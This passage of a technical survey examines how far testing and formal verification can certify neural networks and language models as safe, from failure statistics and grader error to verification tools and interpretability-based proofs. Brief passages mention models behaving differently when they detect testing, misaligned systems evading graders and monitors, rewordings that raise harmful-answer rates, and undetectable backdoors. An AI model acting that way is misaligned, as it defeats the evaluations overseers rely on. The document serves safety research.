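The last column matters because people query language models billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). The chance of at least one failure in $N$ uses is $1-(1-p)^N$, so a model that fails once in a million uses has a 63% chance of failing at least once in the next million. To keep the chance of any failure in $N$ uses below 1%, $p$ has to be below about $0.01/N$. Showing that takes about $300N$ trials without a failure, which is 300 times the number of uses in the deployment.

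### The same limit in flight software

Engineers ran into this problem decades ago with civil aircraft, which must have fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that this requirement is reasonable because, if one critical system only just met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

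*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a system with a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of $10^{10}$ hours before it fails, so waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

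Some engineers hoped to shorten the test by extrapolating from how fast a program improves as they fix its bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the requirement, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first, so each fix helps less than the one before. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a record of failure-free operation doesn't automatically carry over to the repaired program. The same applies when a company retrains a language model to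 remove a failure. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

Running enough tests is easier for a language model than for a flight controller. A flight controller handles about ten inputs a second, so its permitted failure rate per input is about $3 \times 10^{-15}$. For a system that receives one input a day but can process ten a second in testing, Butler and Finelli's estimate of the testing time required falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. A company that already serves billions of queries a day could generate 3 million test answers, or even 3 billion. But the test inputs must resemble those in deployment, and someone has to decide whether each answer was a failure.

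### When deployment differs from the test

Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program is reliable only in a particular environment, and that in 1993 nobody could use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another. We can do so if we know how much the two differ. Let $D(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in the test and $D'(x)$ its probability in deployment, and suppose no input is more than $W$ times as likely in deployment. With $f(x) = 1$ for a failure and 0 otherwise,

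$$R_{D'} = \sum_x D'(x)f(x) \le W\sum_x D(x)f(x) = W R_D.$$

If a test shows a failure rate of at most one in a million and $W$ is 1,000, the deployed model may fail as often as once in a thousand uses. This happens if all the failures are on inputs that are 1,000 times as common in deployment as in testing. To keep the original limit in deployment, a team needs $W$ times as many test inputs.

For text, $W$ can be enormous even when the shift seems mild. A prompt's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so if each token in a 200-token prompt becomes 10% more likely, the whole prompt becomes $1.1^{200}$, or about 190 million, times as likely. If users send any prompt the test could never have included, $W$ is infinite and the bound is useless.

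We can keep part of the guarantee by treating unfamiliar inputs separately. If the ratio exceeds $W$ for a share $q$ of deployment inputs, the risk is at most $WR_D + q$. With $R_D$ at one in a million, $W = 100$ and $q = 0.1\%$, the bound is 0.11%, and nearly all of it comes from the unfamiliar inputs. But measuring $q$ requires data from the deployment itself. Zhu and colleagues similarly exclude live online tools from their reinforcement learning bounds because their theorem doesn't cover an environment that changes after training.

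Most shifts do less harm than the worst case, but small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to get around any safeguards. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 alternatives.

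An attacker can send the same input every time. If that input has probability $D(x)$ in the test, then $W = 1/D(x)$, and the limit $R_D/D(x)$ is below 100% only if the model's total failure rate $R_D$ is smaller than $D(x)$. For a long input, $D(x)$ is too small for any feasible test to show this. Attackers also change their inputs after seeing the model's answers, so the inputs aren't independent.

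A test can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. If the model misbehaves only on inputs that look like real use, and the test contains none, a clean result gives no evidence about its behavior on those inputs. Monitoring the model in use could catch some of this misbehavior, but monitoring is getting harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws on the institute's pre-release tests and reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

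Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input the model could meet in deployment. $W$ is then finite but huge, so the failure rate on the broad distribution has to be correspondingly small. That rate would be far too small to estimate by ordinary sampling.

### Why harm is hard to score

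An image dataset comes with the right labels, so a program can score a classifier by comparing its answers with them. Harm has no such labels, because many different answers to the same prompt can be harmful, and whether they are depends on the circumstances. *Science of Safe AI* gives the example of a robot that spills water, which matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. The workshop's participants offered definitions of safety ranging from "an autonomous car never drives above the speed limit", which a program can check, to "bad things do not happen", which it can't.

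We can define a property like "writes buggy code" precisely in terms of another model's output. Wu and Hilton suggest asking GPT-4 whether the code contains bugs and checking whether its reply ends with "YES". A theorem that uses this definition bounds how often GPT-4 reports a bug, which may differ from how often the code has one.

Suppose the grader misses a share $\beta$ of the harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers is $p$, the grader flags at least $(1-\beta)p$ of all answers. A limit $r$ on the rate of flagged answers therefore gives

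$$p \le \frac{r}{1-\beta}.$$

A grader that misses half of the harmful answers doubles the limit, and one that misses 99% multiplies it by 100. If we know nothing about $\beta$, we have no limit.

False alarms are a smaller problem than missed failures. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a test with 3 million answers produces about 3,000 false alarms, which people can check by hand. Finding the missed failures would mean checking the other 2,997,000 answers.

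$\beta$ is hard to measure because the grader must be tested on harmful answers typical of those this model would give. If the grader catches all of 300 such answers, the zero-failure rule shows with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1%. But if the model gives one harmful answer in a million, collecting 300 takes about 300 million answers and a reliable way to find the harmful ones. Harmful answers that people write for the test, or that come from a weaker model, may be easier to recognize. Training a model against the same grader can raise $\beta$, because it rewards harmful answers that the grader misses. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behavior that evades detection.

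### Certificates from sampling

If a team accepts its grader and its test distribution, it can certify a language model today by drawing prompts, grading the answers and applying the binomial tail bound. The team can also certify the model's behavior on a single prompt by sampling many answers to it.

Angell and colleagues' data show that testing one answer per prompt can miss harmful behavior. They gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. If a request produced no harmful answers in 10,000 attempts, the zero-failure rule limits the probability that any one answer to that exact wording is harmful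 to 0.03%.

Conformal risk control goes a step further and adjusts a system until it meets a chosen limit $\theta$. Suppose a filter gives each answer a danger score, and the system withholds answers that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold can only reduce the number of harmful answers that get through. The team takes $n$ graded prompts and chooses the highest threshold at which the number of harmful answers getting through, $k$, satisfies

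$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \theta.$$

The probability of a harmful answer getting through on the next prompt is then at most $\theta$. If the team also had the next prompt, it could choose the highest threshold that let through at most $\theta(n+1)$ harmful answers in total. The new prompt is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so the probability that it produced one of those answers would be at most $\theta$. The real threshold is at least as strict as this one, because the team counts the unseen prompt as a failure by adding the "+1" in the numerator.

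To reach $\theta = 5\%$, a team needs at least 19 graded prompts, so the method is practical for ordinary errors such as false statements. To reach one in a million, it needs at least 999,999 prompts. That is a third of what the zero-failure rule requires, but the guarantee is weaker because it limits only the average risk over all the sets of prompts the team might have drawn. A system calibrated on one particular set may have a higher risk. A filter that withholds every answer satisfies the theorem, so the certificate is informative only if the team also reports the share of prompts the system answers. The guarantee depends on the grader and the distribution as much as an ordinary test does.

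### Reaching smaller probabilities with fewer samples

Other methods estimate failure rates that are impractical to measure directly, but they don't prove an upper limit on the true rate.

Importance sampling draws answers from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original counts as one thousandth of an answer. Angell and colleagues altered their models by adding a vector that makes harmful answers more likely to the internal activations. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, they matched the results of ordinary sampling, and they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

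Such an estimate is correct on average, but it can be far too low in a particular run. If the original model gives a kind of harmful answer that the altered model rarely produces, a small sample will usually miss it. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples and excluded requests where none of those samples was harmful, so their comparison doesn't test the accuracy of estimates far below one in 10,000.

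Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of queries to a large deployment. For each query they estimate the probability $p$ that the model shows some behavior, and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores the share of queries above $\psi$ roughly follows

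$$\ln(\text{share above } \psi) = a\psi + b.$$

They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to a share of $1/N$ to forecast the worst of $N$ queries.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

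Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability of producing the keyword would exceed 50%. The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and the experiments didn't test distribution shift or adaptive attackers. A forecast that is usually within a factor of ten can help a company decide where to test more, but it can't certify a limit of one in a million.

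### Estimating one-in-a-billion events

Wu and Hilton studied probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ in transformers with only one to four layers. They drew random inputs from eight simple distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. To find the true frequencies, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. The methods they tested could use only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find these events reliably.

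One group of methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the token. The other extrapolated from the model's activations, without needing to find such inputs. The better extrapolation method splits each activation vector into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, so $n$ real samples give $n^2$ artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate, but Wu and Hilton point out that it must fail when such inputs are too hard to find. For example, if a model computes a cryptographic hash, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, although the probability of that output is easy to estimate.

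In a follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, which is the worst kind of error for a safety test. Wu and Hilton had corrected such estimates before scoring them, but fitting the correction required the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. The recombination method instead overestimated the probabilities of the rarest events.

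Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a random activation has a one-in-ten chance of passing each of nine successively harder thresholds, given that it passed the ones before, the whole event has a one-in-a-billion chance. They start with a population of activations, discard those below the current threshold, copy the rest and vary the copies at random. The estimates were less biased than those from the older recombination method but more scattered, and some were severe underestimates. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more than overestimates, recombination did better because it tended to overestimate.

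Both papers concern a single output token, which a company could simply block. The failures that worry Wu and Hilton involve long outputs or a series of actions in the outside world.

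## Has worst-case verification met the same obstacle?

Unlike sampling, worst-case verification can prove that a failure never happens on any input in a stated set. Researchers can compute such proofs exactly for small networks, but for larger ones they rely on approximations, which are often so loose that they permit any answer, just as the early generalization bounds permitted any error rate. Researchers also respond in similar ways, by changing the network or training it to make the proof easier.

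### Exact search

A verifier searches the set $X$ for an input that violates the specification. If it searches all of $X$ and finds none, it has proved that the specification holds on $X$.

Rectified linear units (ReLUs) make the search hard. If we knew whether each unit's input was positive or negative, the network would be a linear function, and a standard solver could settle the question quickly. But $n$ units have up to $2^n$ combinations of signs, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 units.

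*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that skips most of these combinations. The program treats the input and output of each unit as separate variables and lets them be temporarily inconsistent. It then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a unit into its positive and negative cases only if that unit has needed five repairs. After the program had split about 10% of the units, the rest often needed no splitting.

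They tested the program on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs. For 42 of them, they proved that the network never advises "clear of conflict" in specified situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. A property about distant, slower aircraft took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. In one network, the program found an input where the advice differed from the lookup table that the networks were meant to replace.

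Verification time also depends on the size of the input set. Proving that the advice stays the same near one input took six seconds for a small region and four hours for a region ten times as wide.

All these proofs are only about the advice. Katz and colleagues did not prove that aircraft following the advice avoid collisions, and left that to future work.

### Pushing limits through the layers

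A faster approach is to compute limits on each layer's outputs from limits on its inputs. Interval bound propagation records the lowest and highest possible value of each unit, but not how the units depend on each other. Suppose $x$ lies between −1 and 1, two units both carry $x$, and the output subtracts one from the other. The true output is always 0. Interval bound propagation uses only each unit's range, −1 to 1, so it gives the output a range of −2 to 2.

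Linear bound propagation writes each unit as a linear formula in the input. Here both formulas are $x$, so their difference is $x - x = 0$. A ReLU has no exact linear formula, so the CROWN method encloses it between two lines. If the ReLU's input $z$ ranges from −1 to 1, the upper line is $(z+1)/2$, and the lower line can be $\alpha z$ for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

Now suppose that both units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The true output is still 0. Subtracting the lower line of one unit from the upper line of the other gives an upper limit of

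$$\frac{x+1}{2} - \alpha x.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$, this bound can be as high as 1, which is no better than interval arithmetic. With $\alpha = 1/2$, it is 1/2 for every $x$. A refinement called α-CROWN uses gradient descent to look for the best slopes. We can remove the remaining error by branching, or treating $x \ge 0$ and $x \le 0$ as separate cases. Each ReLU is exactly linear in both cases, so the output is 0.

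| Method | Limits if both units carry $x$ | Limits if both units compute ReLU($x$) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −2 to 2 | −1 to 1 |
| Linear limits, best slopes | 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Linear limits with branching | 0 | 0 |

Tighter limits take more computation. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) explains that CROWN first tightens the limits inside the network with a series of extra passes, and that α-CROWN repeats the backward pass at every step of its search for slopes. Branching repeats the work for every case, and splitting another unit can double the number of cases. Only units whose input could be either positive or negative need splitting, so small input regions are easier because they tend to leave fewer such units.

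The looseness can also grow exponentially with depth. Suppose every unit adds up 100 inputs, each weighted by 0.1 or −0.1. If all the units are active, interval arithmetic makes the intervals ten times wider at each layer, or 100,000 times wider after five layers. Independent changes to the inputs would mostly cancel, so the typical change would stay about the same size from layer to layer. Norm-based generalization bounds fail for a similar reason, since they multiply together the most that each layer can magnify its input.

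### Training a network to be verifiable

Limits on a classifier's scores are useless if they allow any class to score highest, and interval limits for ordinary deep networks are usually that loose. Researchers therefore include the limits in the training objective. The training program computes the worst scores that the limits allow in a small region around each image, then adjusts the weights so that the right class still scores highest. Rivasplata and colleagues similarly trained networks on a PAC-Bayes bound. In both cases, the networks became less accurate.

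Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) used a version of this method in *Certified Training*. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network provably classifies correctly under every allowed change to the image. On CIFAR-10, when every color value could change by up to 2 of its 255 levels, their network had an ordinary accuracy of 79% and a certified accuracy of 63%. When the values could change by up to 8 levels, the figures were 52% and 35%. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Göring and colleagues tested was right about 96% of the time, but had no such proof.

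### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes this year's contest, in which 13 tools worked on 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. α,β-CROWN, which combines optimized linear bounds with branching, came first. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, came second. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third.

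The table gives the sizes of some of the networks and the average time allowed per problem.

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs that can vary | Problems | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 2 minutes |
| SafeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 20 seconds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 100 seconds |
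| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 20 minutes |

Verification tools now have about two minutes to solve each ACAS Xu problem, although some of these problems took Reluplex hours. The number of weights alone is a poor measure of difficulty, which also depends on the size of the input set and the number of units that can switch. SafeNLP's network is far smaller than any language model.

A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The organizers accept a claim that a property fails only if the tool supplies an input that breaks it. They generally don't know the right answers in advance, so a false proof that a property holds can go unnoticed if no other tool finds such an input.

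Rounding is a further problem because most verifiers reason about networks with exact real numbers, but computers run them in floating-point arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, the function $x/(1+|x|)$. In exact arithmetic it never decreases as $x$ rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic its value falls from 0.9375 to about 0.9374999 when $x$ rises from 15 to about 15.000003. They report that such errors are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that verifiers produce.

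Verifying the program code directly would take rounding into account, but the tools for this are much less advanced. Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers were right in 11% of cases and wrong in 3%, and gave no verdict in the rest.

### Adding noise to the input

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without analyzing the network's layers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common answer. As with Dziugaite and Roy's noisy weights, the guarantee covers the noisy version of the model, not the original.

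Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common answer and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Let $\Phi^{-1}$ convert a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. Moving the input by a distance $r$ changes $\Phi^{-1}$ of any answer's probability by at most $r/\sigma$, whatever the network. The leading answer therefore can't change until the input has moved by at least

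$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input values. If $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 99\%$ and $p_B = 1\%$, the radius $R$ is about 1.16.

We don't know the true probabilities, so we estimate them by sampling. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence that $p_A$ is at least 99.93%, which gives a radius of 1.6 at $\sigma = 0.5$. Doubling the radius would take roughly 90 billion copies, all getting the same answer. More noise also increases the radius, but it makes the images harder to recognize.

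Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this radius in 2019 and applied the method to a 50-layer ImageNet network. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the smoothed network classified 67% of test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 49% at a distance of 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, it classified 44% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 19% at a distance of 2. The same type of network classifies about 76% correctly without noise.

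### Bounding the success of attacks on new images

A smoothing certificate covers one image at a time. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024) used PAC-Bayes in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* to extend the guarantee to unseen images. They wanted to bound the adversarial risk, the probability that an attacker can cause an error on a new image by moving it less than $R$.

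The adversarial risk is hard to compute because it depends on the worst change to each image. The bound therefore uses a robust loss instead, which is 0 if the smoothed network is right and its certified radius is at least $R$, and 1 otherwise. Any image that can be attacked successfully has a robust loss of 1, so the average robust loss is at least as high as the adversarial risk. Random sampling can estimate this average on the training images, and the usual PAC-Bayes inequality then bounds it on new images.

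The resulting guarantee is statistical over images and worst-case over small changes to each one. It covers an attacker who slightly alters an image drawn from the usual distribution, but not one who chooses the starting image.

Mustafa and colleagues got nonvacuous bounds on MNIST with a network of 4.8 million weights and on CIFAR-10 with one of 41 million. Training and certifying the CIFAR-10 network took about 30 hours on eight high-end GPUs. Networks trained without noise didn't get reasonable certificates, even when they were smoothed after training. Training against stronger attacks improved the bounds for large changes to the input but worsened them for changes smaller than 0.2.

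Most of the learning happened in the prior, which was trained on half of the MNIST images and 70% of the CIFAR-10 images. With a prior that used no data, the CIFAR-10 network was no better than random guessing. Measuring certified accuracy on held-out images would therefore be a simpler way to get a similar guarantee, as held-out testing was for ordinary error.

The bounds may also be looser than they appear in the paper's graphs. Mustafa and colleagues estimated the average over the posterior from 300 random networks, so the bounds need a margin for sampling error. The formula in the main text divides one term of this margin by the number of images, but the appendix correctly divides it by the number of networks. For a robust loss of 30% on 15,000 images, the margin is about 9 percentage points with the appendix's formula and 1 point with the main text's. The paper doesn't make clear which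 formula was used for the graphs.

### What a small region leaves out

Most of these proofs are about robustness because researchers can specify it formally, unlike properties that depend on meaning. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that anyone who could specify which pictures show a dog probably wouldn't need a neural network. "Small changes to this picture don't change the answer" is easy to specify, but it doesn't imply that the answer is right, since it also holds for a classifier that calls every picture a dog.

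Distance in pixel space is also a poor measure of similarity. An ImageNet picture usually enters the network as about 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1. A distance of 0.5, spread evenly over all of them, changes each by about a third of a brightness level. If shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel typically changes each value by five levels, the shifted picture is about 7.6 from the original. That is far outside the certified region, though most people wouldn't notice the shift.

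For text, even defining a region is difficult, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a paraphrase can change every word without changing the meaning. A model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and we can draw a ball around the embedding, but most points in the ball don't correspond to any text. The ball also leaves out the rewordings that made some models much more likely to give harmful answers in Angell and colleagues' tests.

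### Verifying a guardrail's last layer

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to avoid this problem by defining the region inside the model. They studied guardrail classifiers built from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B to detect harmful prompts. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and recorded the activations just before the last layer. They then drew boxes around these activations and asked whether the classifier would flag every point in a box as harmful.

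The last layer computes a weighted sum of the activations $x_i$, adds a constant $b$, and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. If $x_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the lowest possible sum is

$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\, w_i u_i) + b.$$

This is interval arithmetic, but it is exact because each activation appears only once. The computation takes almost no time, even for a model with 8 billion weights, because it leaves out all the earlier layers.

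Every set of boxes failed the test. For the single boxes, no proof was necessary, because each contained toxic texts that the classifier had already missed. The classifiers gave some of these texts scores between 0.002 and 0.07, far below the thresholds for flagging them. Other counterexamples may be points that no real prompt produces, and Kezins and colleagues could not turn them back into text.

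A successful proof would also have covered little for Llama, the largest model, because its single box contained only 23% of the held-out toxic texts.

They also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the activations and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would flag, which was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These percentages describe the fitted distributions, not real prompts. In an ordinary test at the same threshold, the Llama classifier caught all 100 toxic texts. A much lower threshold raised BERT's figure to 100%, but the BERT classifier then also flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts.

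### Proving a limit on drug concentration

Verification works better when the property is a simple numerical limit. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network to choose doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. They proved that, in their model of the body, the doses never push the concentration above a safe limit $C_{\text{safe}}$, however long treatment lasts.

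A verifier can't check infinitely many doses one by one, so they looked for a condition on a single dose that would be enough. Let $c$ be the concentration when the network chooses a dose $f(c)$, and let $\kappa$ be the peak rise in concentration per unit of drug. The condition is

$$c + \kappa f(c) \le C_{\text{safe}} \quad \text{for every } c \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } C_{\text{safe}}.$$

In the model, each dose reaches its peak before the next one is due, so by the time the network chooses a new dose, the drug from earlier doses can only decline. The total never exceeds $c$ plus the new dose's peak, and the condition keeps that sum within the limit. The same argument applies to every later dose.

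The condition is linear in $c$ and $f(c)$, so Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, could check it. The network has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and the check covers stated ranges of age, weight, temperature and white blood cell count. Sirman and colleagues proved the rest in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The Rocq proof assumes Marabou's result is correct, so an error in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof.

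The proof doesn't show that the treatment works. A controller that gives almost no drug also meets the condition, and Sirman and colleagues didn't evaluate their network's dosing. The theorem assumes that the controller receives the exact concentration and that the body behaves like a single container with known rates of absorption and elimination. It also assumes oral doses, although hospitals treat severe infections with intravenous vancomycin. The total leaves out any drug already in the blood, but the same argument could cover that.

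### What complexity theory rules out

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input breaks even a simple property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. A method that did this quickly for every network would also lead to fast solutions for thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution. Unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt, no verifier can give a correct answer for every network and property in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

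Other safety properties are even harder to verify. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a network misbehave whenever it appears in the input. Finding one requires a search over possible triggers as well as a search over inputs, because the trigger has to work on every input. Wurm (2026) proves in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that, for triggers built from a fixed set of values, this problem is one level above robustness in the standard hierarchy of difficulty. Under the usual assumptions, a limited number of robustness checks therefore can't replace the search for triggers. Verification is also harder when the weights are uncertain, for example because of memory faults, even in a network with no ReLUs.

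Like Gastpar and colleagues' theorem about generalization bounds, these results rule out only a method that works for every network. A verifier can still be fast on many networks, especially those trained to be verifiable, and return "unknown" on the rest. It may also be able to use knowledge of how a particular network works.

That helps a developer who can choose which network to train, but not a customer who receives a finished network from an untrusted supplier. Wurm cites Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier can plant a backdoor that no efficient method can detect.

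## Can understanding a network's workings make a proof about it tighter?

Interval bounds are loose partly because they allow for combinations of activations that never occur. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms that trained networks have learned, may let researchers rule out many of those combinations without checking them one by one. Researchers have mostly tested this on very small networks, where they can also measure the exact accuracy by trying every input and compare it with the accuracy that a shorter proof guarantees.

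### The largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible lists.

Each network has one attention head, which takes a weighted average of the numbers in the list and copies the result to the output. Almost regardless of the list's order, the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it in value, so the largest number usually dominates the average.

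A proof about such a network consists of a mathematical argument that a certain program never overstates the accuracy of any network with this design, and a record of running that program on one network's weights. The record makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measure length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. The proof gives a lower bound on accuracy over all possible lists, weighted equally. The bound has no failure probability because no sampling is involved.

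| What the program checks | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every list | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Lists with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Groups of such lists, assuming the worst in each | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same groups, with cheaper approximations of two components | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% |

The 95.3% proof relies on attention taking an average. If the network is right on every list made up of the largest number, the last number and one of the others, it must also be right when the others appear together. This reduces the work by a factor of about four million. The 70.2% proof also uses what the researchers learned about the weights. Numbers well below the largest get little attention, so the program can treat them as a group.

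Even 28.3% is nonvacuous, since always answering 63 would be right only 6.1% of the time.

Short proofs need careful bookkeeping as well as understanding. Suppose we want the minimum of $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$ without trying every combination of $x$, $y$ and $z$. If we minimize $f$ and $g$ separately, we may use a different $y$ in each. With $f = y$, $g = -y$ and $y$ between −1 and 1, this gives −2, although the sum is always 0. Gross and colleagues average $g$ over $z$ and add that average to $f$, so they minimize only the remainder of $g$ separately. In this example the remainder is zero and the answer is exact. Without this step, the 70.2% bound drops to 34.9%.

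The shorter proofs required more understanding. Gross and colleagues counted the numbers that each proof leaves unexplained and the program therefore has to look up. Checking every list leaves about a billion numbers unexplained, while the 95.3% proof leaves about 16,000 and the 70.2% proof about 8,000. Some proofs assume that attention depends only on a number's size. Among these, proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for networks that fit the assumption better.

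Understanding a network thus made short proofs about it tighter, but no proof gave a better bound than checking every list. Someone who accepts a statistical guarantee could instead test a random sample of lists.

### Small errors that add up

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. One component of the product is about 620 times as strong as the next, so that component alone describes the product almost completely. Multiplying the full matrices takes a lot of computation, which Gross and colleagues tried to reduce by approximating each matrix separately and bounding what was left over.

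Each leftover was small, but the researchers didn't know how the leftovers combine, so they had to assume that they reinforce one another as much as possible. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude above the true error, which made the accuracy bound trivial.

Better interpretability may not fix this. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up across layers. If so, a researcher could understand all of the meaningful structure in a network and still have no short proof that the rest is harmless.

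### Clock arithmetic and permutations

Two follow-ups applied the method to networks with ReLUs, which the first study left out. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add two numbers modulo 59, like a clock with 59 hours. They found that the layer of 512 ReLUs approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac k2(a+b)+\phi)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

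Here $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a possible answer and $k$ is one of a few frequencies the network learned. The right side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Each unit contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve.

The curve's slope is at most 2, which limits the error of each rectangle. Adding up these limits takes time proportional to the number of units, and the total bounds the error for every $a$, $b$ and $c$. For the network they studied most closely, Yip and colleagues proved that the relative error was at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. The true errors were 3% to 5%. Errors from neighboring rectangles partly cancel, but the researchers had no fast way to prove how much. The bound covers only this layer's approximation, not how often the network gets a sum wrong.

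Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) obtained bounds on accuracy in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Their networks combine two reorderings of five objects into one, and the 120 possible reorderings make 14,400 pairs. According to their explanation, the network represents each reordering by how it rearranges a set of points in space, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions.

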